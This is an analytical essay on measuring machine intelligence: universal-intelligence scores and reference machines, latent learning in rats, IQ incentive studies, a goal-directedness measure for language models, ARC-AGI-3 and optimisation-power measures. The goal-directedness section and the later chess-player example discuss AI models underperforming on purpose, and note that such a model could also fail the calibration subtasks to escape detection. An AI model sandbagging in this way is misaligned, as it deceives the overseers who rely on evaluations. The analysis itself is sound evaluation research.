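Alexander and Hutter find a similar idea in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, where Socrates argues that an ignorant person who wanted to lie would sometimes tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise person could lie every time. They treat the ordinary score as a measure of performance and its absolute value as a measure of how consistently an agent can push its rewards to one extreme or the other, without choosing between the two scores.

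With the absolute value, the reward seeker and its dual, the reward hater, both score 0.9, but the red-lover still scores zero. The measure now allows for two final goals, getting as much reward as possible and getting as little as possible, while the orthogonality thesis is about almost all final goals. It would also give zero to an agent that sought reward in half of its tests and punishment in the other half, if the agent were equally good at both and the halves had equal weight, because its positive and negative scores would cancel out.

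A natural fix is to drop the sign in each world before taking the average. The red-lover would then score 1 in both worlds and beat the seeker's 0.9, but so would a broken machine whose arm had jammed on the red lever. The red-lover and the machine take the same actions in this test, so no score based only on those actions can tell them apart.

Knowing the sign of an agent's score would also be useful in practice, because we could reverse the rewards of an agent with a negative score and get the same benefit from it as from its dual. But for some symmetric machines, no program can always work out the sign from a description of the agent. Alexander and Hutter construct one such machine around an environment that first gives a reward of 0.01 and then lets the agent submit a computer program. Submitting one lowers the agent's total reward by 0.51, then raises it by 1 if the program ever finishes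 running. The sign of an agent's score can then depend on whether its program finishes, which no program can always work out. Their paper leaves open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

### Changing the weights

All of these lever scores depend on the two worlds counting equally. If the tester instead gives world A a weight of 0.95 and world B 0.05, the red-lover scores 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, and the seeker scores 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81.

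| Agent | World A | World B | Equal weights | Absolute value of the equal-weights score | 0.95 on world A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker (tries blue first) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Its dual | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −0.99 |
| Red-lover | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Red-lover expecting a prize | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Under the new weights, the red-lover scores well above the seeker instead of well below it, though its behavior hasn't changed. It would now score higher if it didn't expect a prize, because that expectation makes it waste a press on blue. The dual's score is no longer the opposite of the seeker's, since the theorem requires equal weights. If we took absolute values, the dual would come first with 0.99.

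The best possible agent still responds to rewards. A seeker that tried red first would score 0.99 under the new weights, because it would lose only one press in world B. AIXI is in this position when its starting beliefs match the tester's weights. But most agents' beliefs won't match those weights, and then an agent that ignores rewards can outscore one that responds to them, if its own goal happens to lead it to high-scoring actions.

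A small change in the reference machine can produce this result. If world A takes four fewer bits to describe than world B in the chosen programming language, it gets sixteen times the weight, or about 94% of the total. The red-lover then wins by about 0.88 to 0.81.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that the problem can be arbitrarily bad. For any environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment determines almost all of every agent's score. In Hibbard's construction, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, which therefore has a weight of 1/2. The program for any other environment is its old program with a long row of zeros in front. Programs that start with a shorter row of zeros never finish.

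If the row has eleven zeros, the other environments have a total weight of less than 0.001. Every agent's score is then half the reward it gets in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001. Hibbard used Legg and Hutter's original rewards, so in world A we can let the red lever give a reward of 0.1 and the blue lever give none. If the tester chooses that world, the red-lover scores at least 0.5, and every agent scores less than 0.501.

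Hibbard worries more generally that, when scores are combined in this way, a few lucky actions in simple environments may count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. He also questions whether short programs deserve extra weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but this measure uses programs as questions, and longer ones tend to be harder.

Giving environments equal weights is not a general solution. Hibbard considered environments with a limited number of internal states that never return to a state they have left. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. In the lever example, this is like tossing a new coin to decide the reward for each press. The seeker could learn nothing about the tenth press from the first nine, so it would average zero, just like the red-lover.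 A useful measure has to favour environments where the past helps an agent predict the future, and the tester has to decide which kinds of pattern to favour.

Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of machine can drastically lower even AIXI's score. Using a version of universal intelligence that discounts later rewards, they kept AIXI fixed and looked for weights that would give it a low score. Almost all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores close to zero, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to the maximum.

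They also kept the measure fixed and changed AIXI's beliefs. With the dogmatic prior, which ties AIXI to an arbitrary policy, AIXI can score almost as low as its twin sister. With the same trick, any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as we like on some machine. So the red-lover also scores close to the maximum on some machine.

The choice of machine matters much less in pure prediction, where a constant factor between the weights does little harm. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the field's usual practice of relying only on theorems that hold for every universal machine (one that can imitate all the others). A predictor with a poor starting point makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees the data whatever it predicts. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if its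 starting beliefs lead it to avoid the blue lever, it may never discover that the lever gives a reward.

### Which machine?

Alexander and Hutter suggest symmetry as one property that a good reference machine should have. It would rule out the 0.95 and 0.05 weights. They also suggest a symmetry between actions, so that renaming or swapping them doesn't change an agent's score. That would also require equal weights for our two worlds, since swapping the levers turns one into the other. But adding a single bit can make any machine symmetric, so the requirement still leaves a huge choice of machines. A tester could give almost all the weight to worlds A and B together, and an agent would then only need to be good with levers to score well.

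Symmetry between rewards and punishments stops the red-lover from getting a high score by luck, but it also guarantees the red-lover a score of zero, which a supporter of the orthogonality thesis might not want. The more evenly the test balances rewards and punishments, the less it can show about an agent that responds to neither.

Another reply is that the machines in these proofs are unnatural and a sensible tester would never use one. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, mentions choosing the machine with the fewest internal states, an idea he credits to Legg and Hutter. Leike and Hutter accept that their own bad machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They describe how Markus Müller tried to derive a stable set of probabilities for universal machines from how easily they can simulate one another, but found that no such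 set exists.

One could instead require short translators in both directions between the reference machine and some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest to me that this requirement would exclude machines that favour complicated policies much more reliably than machines that favour simple ones. Suppose that a dogmatic machine keeps AIXI on a policy until its expected reward falls below 0.01. Programs for the standard machine need at most about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction has to include the favoured policy, but it can still be short if that policy is as simple as "always press red".

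Related work has the same problem. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) criticises a measure by the AI researcher François Chollet because an "allegedly innocent" constant makes part of it highly dependent on the programming language. The paper allows that one could fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) partly answers the question of what to exclude. If some class of machines is especially good for prediction, that class can't allow arbitrary weights.

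Legg and Veness were more optimistic and had some evidence. They used a very simple programming language with eight symbols, generated thousands of random environments and tested a series of learning agents. In their longest runs, of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, from random play at the bottom to an approximation of AIXI at the top. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order of observations and rewards, made no real difference. They call this only one data point, but note that it was the first machine they tried.

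This is fairly good evidence that the machine need not matter much when we compare agents that learn from reward. Apart from the random one, every agent in their test chose its actions by estimating rewards. They did not include a skilful agent with a different goal. If such an agent had ignored the rewards, the reversing bit would have given it a score of about zero. They also expect a very powerful agent such as AIXI to do well on any machine if it can practise on sample environments first. Practice would not help the red-lover, because it already knows what it wants to press.

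*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a very different reference machine, a language model. Its test has no rewards and asks an AI system to continue sequences. A simple machine would need a long program to list the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy, but a language model needs only that phrase. The difficulty of a question is roughly the fewest bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, plus an allowance for the reasoning it needs. Using a language model makes the choice of machine less arbitrary for people, though Hernández-Orallo accepts that it builds in a bias towards English and Western culture.

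The choice of reference model still affects the results. With Qwen3-14B, Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimated accuracy falls to a third at 171 bits of difficulty, and Claude Fable 5.1's at 165. With Phi-4, the figures are 162 for Gemini and 174 for Claude, so their order reverses. The reversal may be partly due to chance, because the reference models approved different sets of questions, 51 for Qwen3-14B and 38 for Phi-4.

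Alexander and Hutter also suggest that we could welcome this dependence, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. A tester who cares about chess could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Alexander and colleagues later proved that, under mild conditions, every measure of this type is equivalent to performance in a single mixture environment, like the one that defines AIXI. Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing one very complicated task.

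I think this is the most sensible reading of the scores, but it makes a high score less impressive. The red-lover's 0.90 might count as red-lever intelligence, but the jammed machine would have just as much. Both score well because the tester has put nearly all the weight on a world where pressing red is right.

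## Do tests of animals, people and AI systems confuse ability with willingness?

Legg and Hutter took their reward channel from animal research, and they repeat that field's warning that when a subject has only rewards to guide it, solving the task is confounded with learning what the task is. Suppose a rat needs fifty trials to learn to press a lever only when a light is on. Its score is the same whether it found the rule hard or spent forty of those trials discovering that the lever had anything to do with food.

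A low score may also mean that the animal didn't much want the food. Legg and Hutter cite the psychologist Euan Macphail on the danger that people will design tests to suit their own senses, movements and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than by their other senses. Macphail argues that apparent differences in intelligence between species may really be differences in senses, movement or motivation.

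Suppose a rat learns a maze in ten trials and a turtle needs forty, with the same food pellet at the end. The turtle may be a slower learner, or it may eat less often and have less reason to hurry. Using the same pellet doesn't make the test fair, because nobody knows how much a turtle values a pellet. A tester could make the turtle hungrier and see whether it learns faster. If it stayed much slower than the rat at every level of hunger, motivation would be a less convincing explanation, but checking this would take many more tests.

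### Rats that learned without a reward

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik showed that an animal can know more than its score reflects. They ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook figure based on their data, covers 17 days. The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never found any improved only a little. The third group's errors fell sharply on day 12, when, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well as those that had found food from the start.

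The timing makes this convincing. The food was at the end of the maze, so the rats found it on day 11 only after finishing their run. By day 12, they had completed one rewarded trial, while the first group had completed eleven. They are very unlikely to have learned the whole maze from a single meal, so they must have learned most of it on the days without food. Tolman called this latent learning.

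A tester who stopped on day 10 would have concluded that the third group knew little about the maze. She would have avoided the mistake by trying another reward. Universal intelligence also does this in principle, since it covers the same maze with and without food. But a new reward helps only if the agent wants it. If Tolman and Honzik's rats had not been hungry, they would probably have kept wandering after day 11, and nobody would have known what they had learned. So a sudden improvement is good evidence of hidden ability, but a lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

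### Paying people to try harder

Most people who take an IQ test get nothing for a high score. If many of them don't try, their scores partly measure how much they care. In *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing* (2011), Angela Duckworth and colleagues pooled earlier studies that offered people money or prizes for doing well. The Bet On It blog post *What Is IQ* quotes the main result, that incentives raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.89) across 46 samples with 2,008 people in total. One standard deviation is usually 15 IQ points, so scores rose by nearly 10 points.

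The effect also seemed to depend on people's initial scores. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reports a gain of about four points for people with above-average scores and almost fifteen for people with below-average scores. If that were right, many low scorers would be much more able than their scores suggest.

One of the pooled studies, published in 1978 by the child psychologist Stephen Breuning, reported that record albums, portable radios and tickets to sporting events boosted IQ scores. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), a US government investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work. The journal retracted the 1978 study in December 2024, and Duckworth and her co-authors then redid their analysis without it.

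The effect shrank but was still statistically significant. The more serious problem was publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and not those that find none. In 2011, only one of the authors' four tests had found signs of it, but now all four did. Correcting for it reduced the effect to 0.16 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. The authors retracted the whole paper in May 2025.

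A second study in the same paper did not need correcting. The researchers watched videos of adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how motivated they looked. The more motivated boys tended to score higher and to do better later in life. This is weaker evidence, because a boy who finds the questions easy may well look more motivated.

*Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (Bates and Gignac, 2022) had already cast doubt on the large effect, using six new studies with 4,208 adults. Three studies asked people how hard they had tried, and reported effort correlated modestly with test scores, at about 0.28. The other three were randomised experiments with payments, involving 1,201 people. None of these experiments found a statistically significant effect, and larger payments worked no better than small ones. Taken together, the experiments showed an effect of 0.17 standard deviations,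 or about 2.5 IQ points.

So the corrected meta-analysis and the new experiments give almost the same figure. The remaining dispute is whether effort has a small effect or none, and Bates has since argued for none in a follow-up paper, *Is trying harder enough?*. In its first study, 393 people rated their effort before and after a short verbal reasoning test. Their scores correlated at 0.24 with the ratings they gave afterwards, but at only 0.03 with the ratings they gave beforehand. People who felt that the test had gone well probably concluded that they must have tried hard. This would also explain at least part of the earlier correlation of 0.28.

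The second study was an experiment with 500 adults. Researchers can't set a person's effort directly, so the study tried to raise it with payments. Everyone took a test that involved imagining folded paper. A randomly chosen half then learned that they would get £2 if they answered at least one more question correctly on a second, similar test. Before the second test, everyone rated how hard they were going to try. If the payment raises effort, and effort raises scores, the payment should also raise scores. Dividing the payment's effect on scores by its effect on effort gives the effect of effort itself.

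The payment raised intended effort only slightly, which makes it hard to measure what a big change would do. The estimated effect of effort on scores was close to zero (0.04), but the reported p-value of 0.89 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction, so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect. PsyPost's *Trying harder on an intelligence test does not actually improve your score* (2026) describes a third experiment that helps reduce this uncertainty because it had more than 1,200 adults. It also used a different questionnaire about effort.

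These were also people who had volunteered for paid research. In the first study, they rated their effort after the test at an average of 21.6 out of a maximum of 25, so most of them had little room to try harder. For willing adults, then, an IQ score seems to measure mostly ability. We can't infer much from this about a bored teenager or someone who wants to fail. Paying a random half of a group shows how much the payment changes the group's average score, which a few people with unusual aims will barely affect.

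### How much of its ability does a language model use?

Everitt and colleagues tried to measure willingness in each language model separately. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". An agent that does badly because it lacks the ability can still be fully goal-directed, provided that it does its best. The formula is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

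A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it performs at chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, which the paper calls "anti-goal-directedness".

It is hard to work out how well an agent would do if it used all of its abilities. To estimate this, Everitt and colleagues break each task into smaller ones and test these separately. One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two toy blocks in a simulated world described in text. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. For a 10-centimetre block, that is about 1 centimetre, and averaging nine measurements would cut it to about a third of a centimetre. A model that measures each block only once will often choose the wrong ones.

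In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors, then simulate the tower task thousands of times. In each simulation, they add errors of the same size to the true heights and choose the two blocks that look tallest. The average height of these towers shows what the model could build if it measured as carefully as it does in the separate test.

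Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. The possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimetres tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 16. If the simulation predicts that a model's towers will average 17.8, but they actually average 17, the model's goal-directedness is (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.56. A second model might measure so badly, even in the separate test, that the simulation predicts an average of only 17. If its real towers also averaged 17, it would score 1, although its towers were no taller than the first model's.

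Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now well behind the best systems. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. None was fully goal-directed, which would be a score of 1, on the tasks that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to that score. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

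More able models did not always score higher. In another task, the models had to arrange blocks into two towers of similar height while the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were excellent at building a tower on request but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable about each model.

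Encouragement helped somewhat, as it should if willingness is part of the problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Even with encouragement, its towers were well short of what its abilities allowed.

This method depends on the model using its abilities in the small tests. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones, which is plausible for a model that tends to cut corners. But AI models can also underperform on purpose. If the model in the example had deliberately measured badly in the separate test too, the simulation might have predicted towers of 17 centimetres instead of 17.8. Its measured goal-directedness would then have been 1, even though it was underperforming throughout.

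The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers train models to be helpful and honest, and may also train them to finish quickly or keep answers short. Everitt and colleagues point out that such aims could conflict with measuring a block twenty times. A model that stops after one measurement may therefore be pursuing a different goal competently.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also looks inside the model. The researchers first checked what their agent could do on standard tests, then changed its environment in controlled ways. Its behaviour held up when the changes didn't make the task harder, and when it had to reach an instrumental goal first. But the difficulty of the task affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant objects that looked like goals. Someone who saw the agent fail might therefore have mistaken confusion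 for a lack of interest.

They then trained probes, simple programs for detecting particular information in a model's internal activity, and used them to look for information relevant to the goal before and after the model reasoned. This could help distinguish an agent that has lost track of its task from one that knows the task and does something else. But even a perfect probe of this kind would not show that the agent wanted to complete the task, since the chess player who loses on purpose also keeps track of the winning moves.

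### A test that doesn't explain the goal

Legg and Hutter treat the confusion between learning a task and solving it as a difficulty to allow for, but the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI reasoning, deliberately combines the two. In the games in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation tells an AI system that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what the controls do.

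Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has several levels. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. The grid has no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The player has to experiment, work out what ends the level and then do it. The score depends on the total number of actions, so a wasted move counts the same whether the player was still looking for the goal or already knew it. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not affect the score.

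For each level, the foundation divides a typical good human player's number of actions by the AI's number, then squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores (1/2)², or 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that takes slightly fewer actions than the person earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so an AI that matches the person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

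The human standard also depends on willingness. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. It then set the standard for each level using only the people who completed that level, which excluded anyone who lost interest and gave up. The AI systems are therefore compared with people who were both able and willing to finish.

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the leading models, at 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table shows the September results alongside December results from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With the developer's adapter, it also keeps its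 earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The gap between the two columns has little to do with what a model wants. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about three times as well once it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first in the official set-up. The model's main problem had been losing track of what it had already worked out, but someone who saw only the official score might have thought that it could not work out the goal or was not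 trying to reach it.

ARC Prize calls one of the skills it tests "goal-setting", and the original paper mentions an agent's "own intrinsic drive". But the designers decide what ends each level. An agent that chose to make the grid symmetrical, and succeeded, would score nothing unless symmetry was the winning condition. It would be very unlikely to win by luck, because the designers aimed to reject any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. A perfect score is strong evidence that an agent can discover a goal someone else has chosen, and that it was willing to pursue that goal for as long as the game lasted.

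### The chess player takes the tests

Suppose a tester uses Tolman and Honzik's method on the chess player whose own goal is to lose convincingly. The tester pays nothing for the first ten games and then offers money for each win. If the player needs the money to enter tournaments, she starts winning at once, and the tester learns how good she is. If she doesn't need it, she keeps losing and looks like a weak player who has reached her limit.

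In an experiment like Bates and Gignac's, the tester would offer money to a random half of several hundred players. Most would already be trying to win, so the money would hardly change the average result. The tester could correctly conclude that ordinary players' results mostly reflect their ability, but that conclusion would be wrong for this player.

Everitt and colleagues' method could do better. The tester would first set some chess puzzles and use them to predict the player's results in real games. If the player solved the puzzles honestly, her game results would fall far short of the prediction. The tester would then know that she was not using all of her ability to win, but not whether she was bored, distracted or losing on purpose. If she also got the puzzles wrong on purpose, her game results would no longer fall short of the prediction.

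In a test like ARC-AGI-3, the player would have to work out for herself that checkmate wins. If she did this in a few moves and then carefully avoided checkmate, she would get the same score as someone who never understood the game.

Each method compares the chess player's play with winning, a goal that the tester has chosen. When she falls short, the tester can rule out that she is doing all she can to win, but she could still have any other goal. When she wins every game, the tester still can't tell why. The same is true of a rat that runs for food, a volunteer who works for £2 and a language model that builds the tallest tower it can. To learn more, the tester would have to ask which goal best explains all of her games, including the ones she lost, instead of scoring her against checkmate.

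## Can intelligence be measured against the agent's own goal instead?

An own-goal measure scores an agent by how well it achieves its own final goal. The chess player who wants to lose convincingly would score well for a season of narrow, natural-looking defeats and badly for a season of accidental wins. The tester would need to write the player's goal as a utility function, which still allows a wide range of goals. As Hibbard notes, a utility function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitive means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.

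The simplest way to measure intelligence against an agent's own goal would be to keep Legg and Hutter's formula but replace the total reward with the agent's own utility. An agent could then score highly just because its utility function assigns high values. Hibbard's work on the measure uses only rewards from the environment, which avoids this problem.

Two gardeners are equally good, but the first wants tomatoes and the second wants beans. The first gardener's utility function gives 1 for each kilo of tomatoes, and the second's gives 1,000 for each kilo of beans. Each grows 12 kilos of the crop they want, so the first scores 12 and the second scores 12,000. But the second would make exactly the same choices if her function gave 1 per kilo, so we can't learn anything about either gardener from the difference in their scores.

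*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an online review of ways to measure how strongly an agent steers events, traces this freedom to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles meet a few weak conditions, it acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function. But anyone can multiply that function by a positive number, or add a constant to it, without changing the agent's choices, so only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. We can say that going from 5 to 10 kilos matters as much to the bean gardener as going from 10 to 15, but not that beans matter more to her than tomatoes do to him.

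One remedy is to scale every agent's utility function from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. If the most either garden could produce is 15 kilos, both gardeners now score 0.8. But someone could credit a rock with the goal of staying put. If its utility function were 1 when it stayed where it was and 0 otherwise, the rock would get a perfect score, higher than either gardener's.

The worst outcome also has too much influence. Suppose we add a plague of locusts with a utility of −985 and no chance of happening. The scale now runs from −985 to 15, so a gardener who grows 12 kilos scores 0.997 and one who grows 6 scores 0.991. Measuring utilities from the worst outcome caused a similar problem in the review, because an invented catastrophe could make the result as low as anyone liked.

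### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, avoids the scale problem by using only the order in which an agent ranks outcomes. The tester counts the outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it got, then divides by the number of possible outcomes. A small share means that the agent hit a small target. These shares can be extremely small. Yudkowsky points out that anyone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He therefore uses a logarithm:

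optimisation power = log₂(possible outcomes / outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

The answer is measured in bits. Each extra bit means the target was half the size, so a result that only one outcome in 1,024 could equal is worth 10 bits.

A panel of ten switches has 1,024 settings. An agent that wants every switch up scores 10 bits if it succeeds. If it gets only nine up, it scores about 6.5 bits, because eleven settings are at least as good (the perfect one and the ten with a single switch down). An agent that wants every switch down can also score 10 bits, and so can the agent that pressed the red lever ten times and got an average test reward of zero.

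Multiplying an agent's utilities by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, so the count stays the same and the two gardeners are on equal terms again. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. With three possible outcomes, the second best is worth about 0.58 bits, whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a way to bring utilities back into the measure. It examines a proposal by John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a set of probabilities, so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of the outcome's description. The result is in bits, but the difference in bits between two actions is just the difference in their expected utilities, so multiplying the utilities by 1,000 also multiplies the difference in bits by 1,000. The paper ends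 without finding a measure that uses utilities, stays the same when they are rescaled and doesn't depend too heavily on the worst outcome.

### What would have happened anyway

The count also depends on which outcomes the tester treats as possible. Suppose the rock could lie in any of about a million places in a field. Only one of them satisfies its supposed goal of staying put, so the rock scores 20 bits, twice as many as the agent with the switches.

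To avoid this, the tester can weight each outcome by its probability in the absence of any optimisation. Yudkowsky intends the figure to show how surprising a result would be if nothing were steering towards it. A rock that nobody touches will almost certainly stay put, so it now scores almost nothing. The score for setting the switches may fall too. If a faulty panel flips each switch up by itself nine times in ten, all ten will be up about 35% of the time, and an agent that wants them up scores only 1.5 bits for the same setting.

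The tester still has to choose these default probabilities. For the chess player, the tester could base them on someone who plays random legal moves. Random moves would lose nearly every game against a competent opponent, so losing by itself would add almost nothing to the chess player's total. Losing after a good fight, without arousing suspicion, would add a lot, because random moves hardly ever produce a good fight. If the tester uses an ordinary club player instead, good fights are common and her total is much smaller.

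A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that most of the difficulty is in choosing the default. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score may reflect the agent's surroundings more than the agent. The commenter also imagines two equally accessible buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though it is no harder to do.

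Another commenter there objects that someone who knew everything about an agent would never be surprised by what it did, so nothing would count as an optimiser. The reply is that the tester should work out how surprising the result would be if there were no optimiser, whatever she knows about the agent. This seems right, but she still has to decide what the world would be like without the optimiser.

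An agent can also score well by luck. If it flicks the switches at random, it will get all ten up once in 1,024 tries on average, and score 10 bits when it does. Yudkowsky suggests that, if the tester can predict the consequences of each plan, they compare the expected utility of the agent's plan with that of all the other possible plans. A lucky result then doesn't raise the score, because the plan behind it was no better than average.

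An early reader asked what separates optimisation power from wealth, which also helps people get unlikely things they want. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits an agent achieves in a single area. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so an intelligent agent has to do well in many areas without wasting resources. The formula for optimisation power includes neither condition, so an agent that tries all 1,024 settings and keeps the best scores the same as one that works out the right setting at once.

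### Kosoy's comparison with random policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel apply a similar idea to policies, the rules by which agents choose actions. They define an agent's intelligence as minus the logarithm of the probability that a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well as the agent's own. Policies are compared by their expected results, so a lucky run doesn't count. But someone has to specify the agent's goal, its starting beliefs and how random policies are drawn.

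In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a programme of research on the mathematics of agents, the formula itself searches for the goal and the beliefs:

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ log₂(1 / P(a random policy does at least as well as π)) − K(U, M) ]

Here "sup" means, in effect, the highest value that any choice of U and M can give. U is a utility function that assigns each endless history of actions and observations a number from 0 to 1. M is a reference machine, which determines the agent's starting beliefs, as it does for AIXI. A random policy does at least as well as π if its expected utility, according to U and those beliefs, is at least as high. Simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. K(U, M) is the complexity, in bits, of the utility function and the machine together.

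The first term is large when few policies do as well as the agent's. The second term penalizes complexity, which prevents the formula from attributing to an agent a goal tailored to its behavior. The table uses invented figures to apply the formula to a rock, a machine that takes its actions from a long random list, and the chess player, with one possible interpretation of each.

| System and supposed goal | Chance that a random policy does as well | Bits from that chance | Bits to describe goal and beliefs | Result |
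|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock: stay put | 1 in 4 | 2 | 20 | −18 |
| List-follower: take exactly the actions on the list | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 | 1,010 | −10 |
| Chess player: lose convincingly | 1 in 2⁶⁰⁰ | 600 | 150 | 450 |

The list-follower hits a much smaller target than the chess player, but describing that target takes as many bits as hitting it adds to the score. The chess player scores high because its goal fits in a sentence or two and takes great skill to achieve.

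Kosoy slightly prefers a variant, g, whose first term is the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent's. She doesn't know whether g and g′ always agree up to a constant. The variant depends much less on the reference machine than universal intelligence does. Switching between two machines with 100-bit translators in each direction can change Legg and Hutter's weights by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but it changes g by at most about 200 bits. A change of that size is negligible for an agent that scores a million, but it could exceed the whole score of an agent that scores 150.

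AIXI gets an infinite score on g because no policy that a computer could run does as well. Any policy that a computer could run scores at most roughly its own complexity. Oddly, a perfect chess player would therefore score low. Its policy has a short description, because a short program with unlimited time could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end. Kosoy accepts that the measure inherits AIXI's problems and will eventually need a notion of complexity that accounts for limited computing.

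The search over M also lets an agent with strange beliefs score well. For example, an agent that believes disaster follows any move of a bishop can still get a good score if the belief is simple to describe and the agent plans well around it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence, by contrast, includes skill at prediction. The measure also doesn't cover every goal. U depends only on actions and observations, so it again leaves out the coin player's wish for her winnings to reach a charity.

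### Working out what an agent wants

Yudkowsky's formula requires the agent's ranking of outcomes, which observers usually have to infer from its behaviour. Under Armstrong's informal test, an agent has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, he is happy to assume that ice cream is among its goals.

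This test is a sensible start, but a marble also passes it, because it ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever someone drops it. Side effects can pass too, such as the dirty bowls that an ice-cream maker always leaves behind. A tester could rule these out by giving the agent a machine that makes ice cream without bowls and seeing whether it still dirties some. It is harder to tell a final goal from an instrumental one. The chess player beats all kinds of opponents during the year when she needs the sponsor's money, so winning passes the test. The test would show that she wins for the money only if it included a start in which she already had it.

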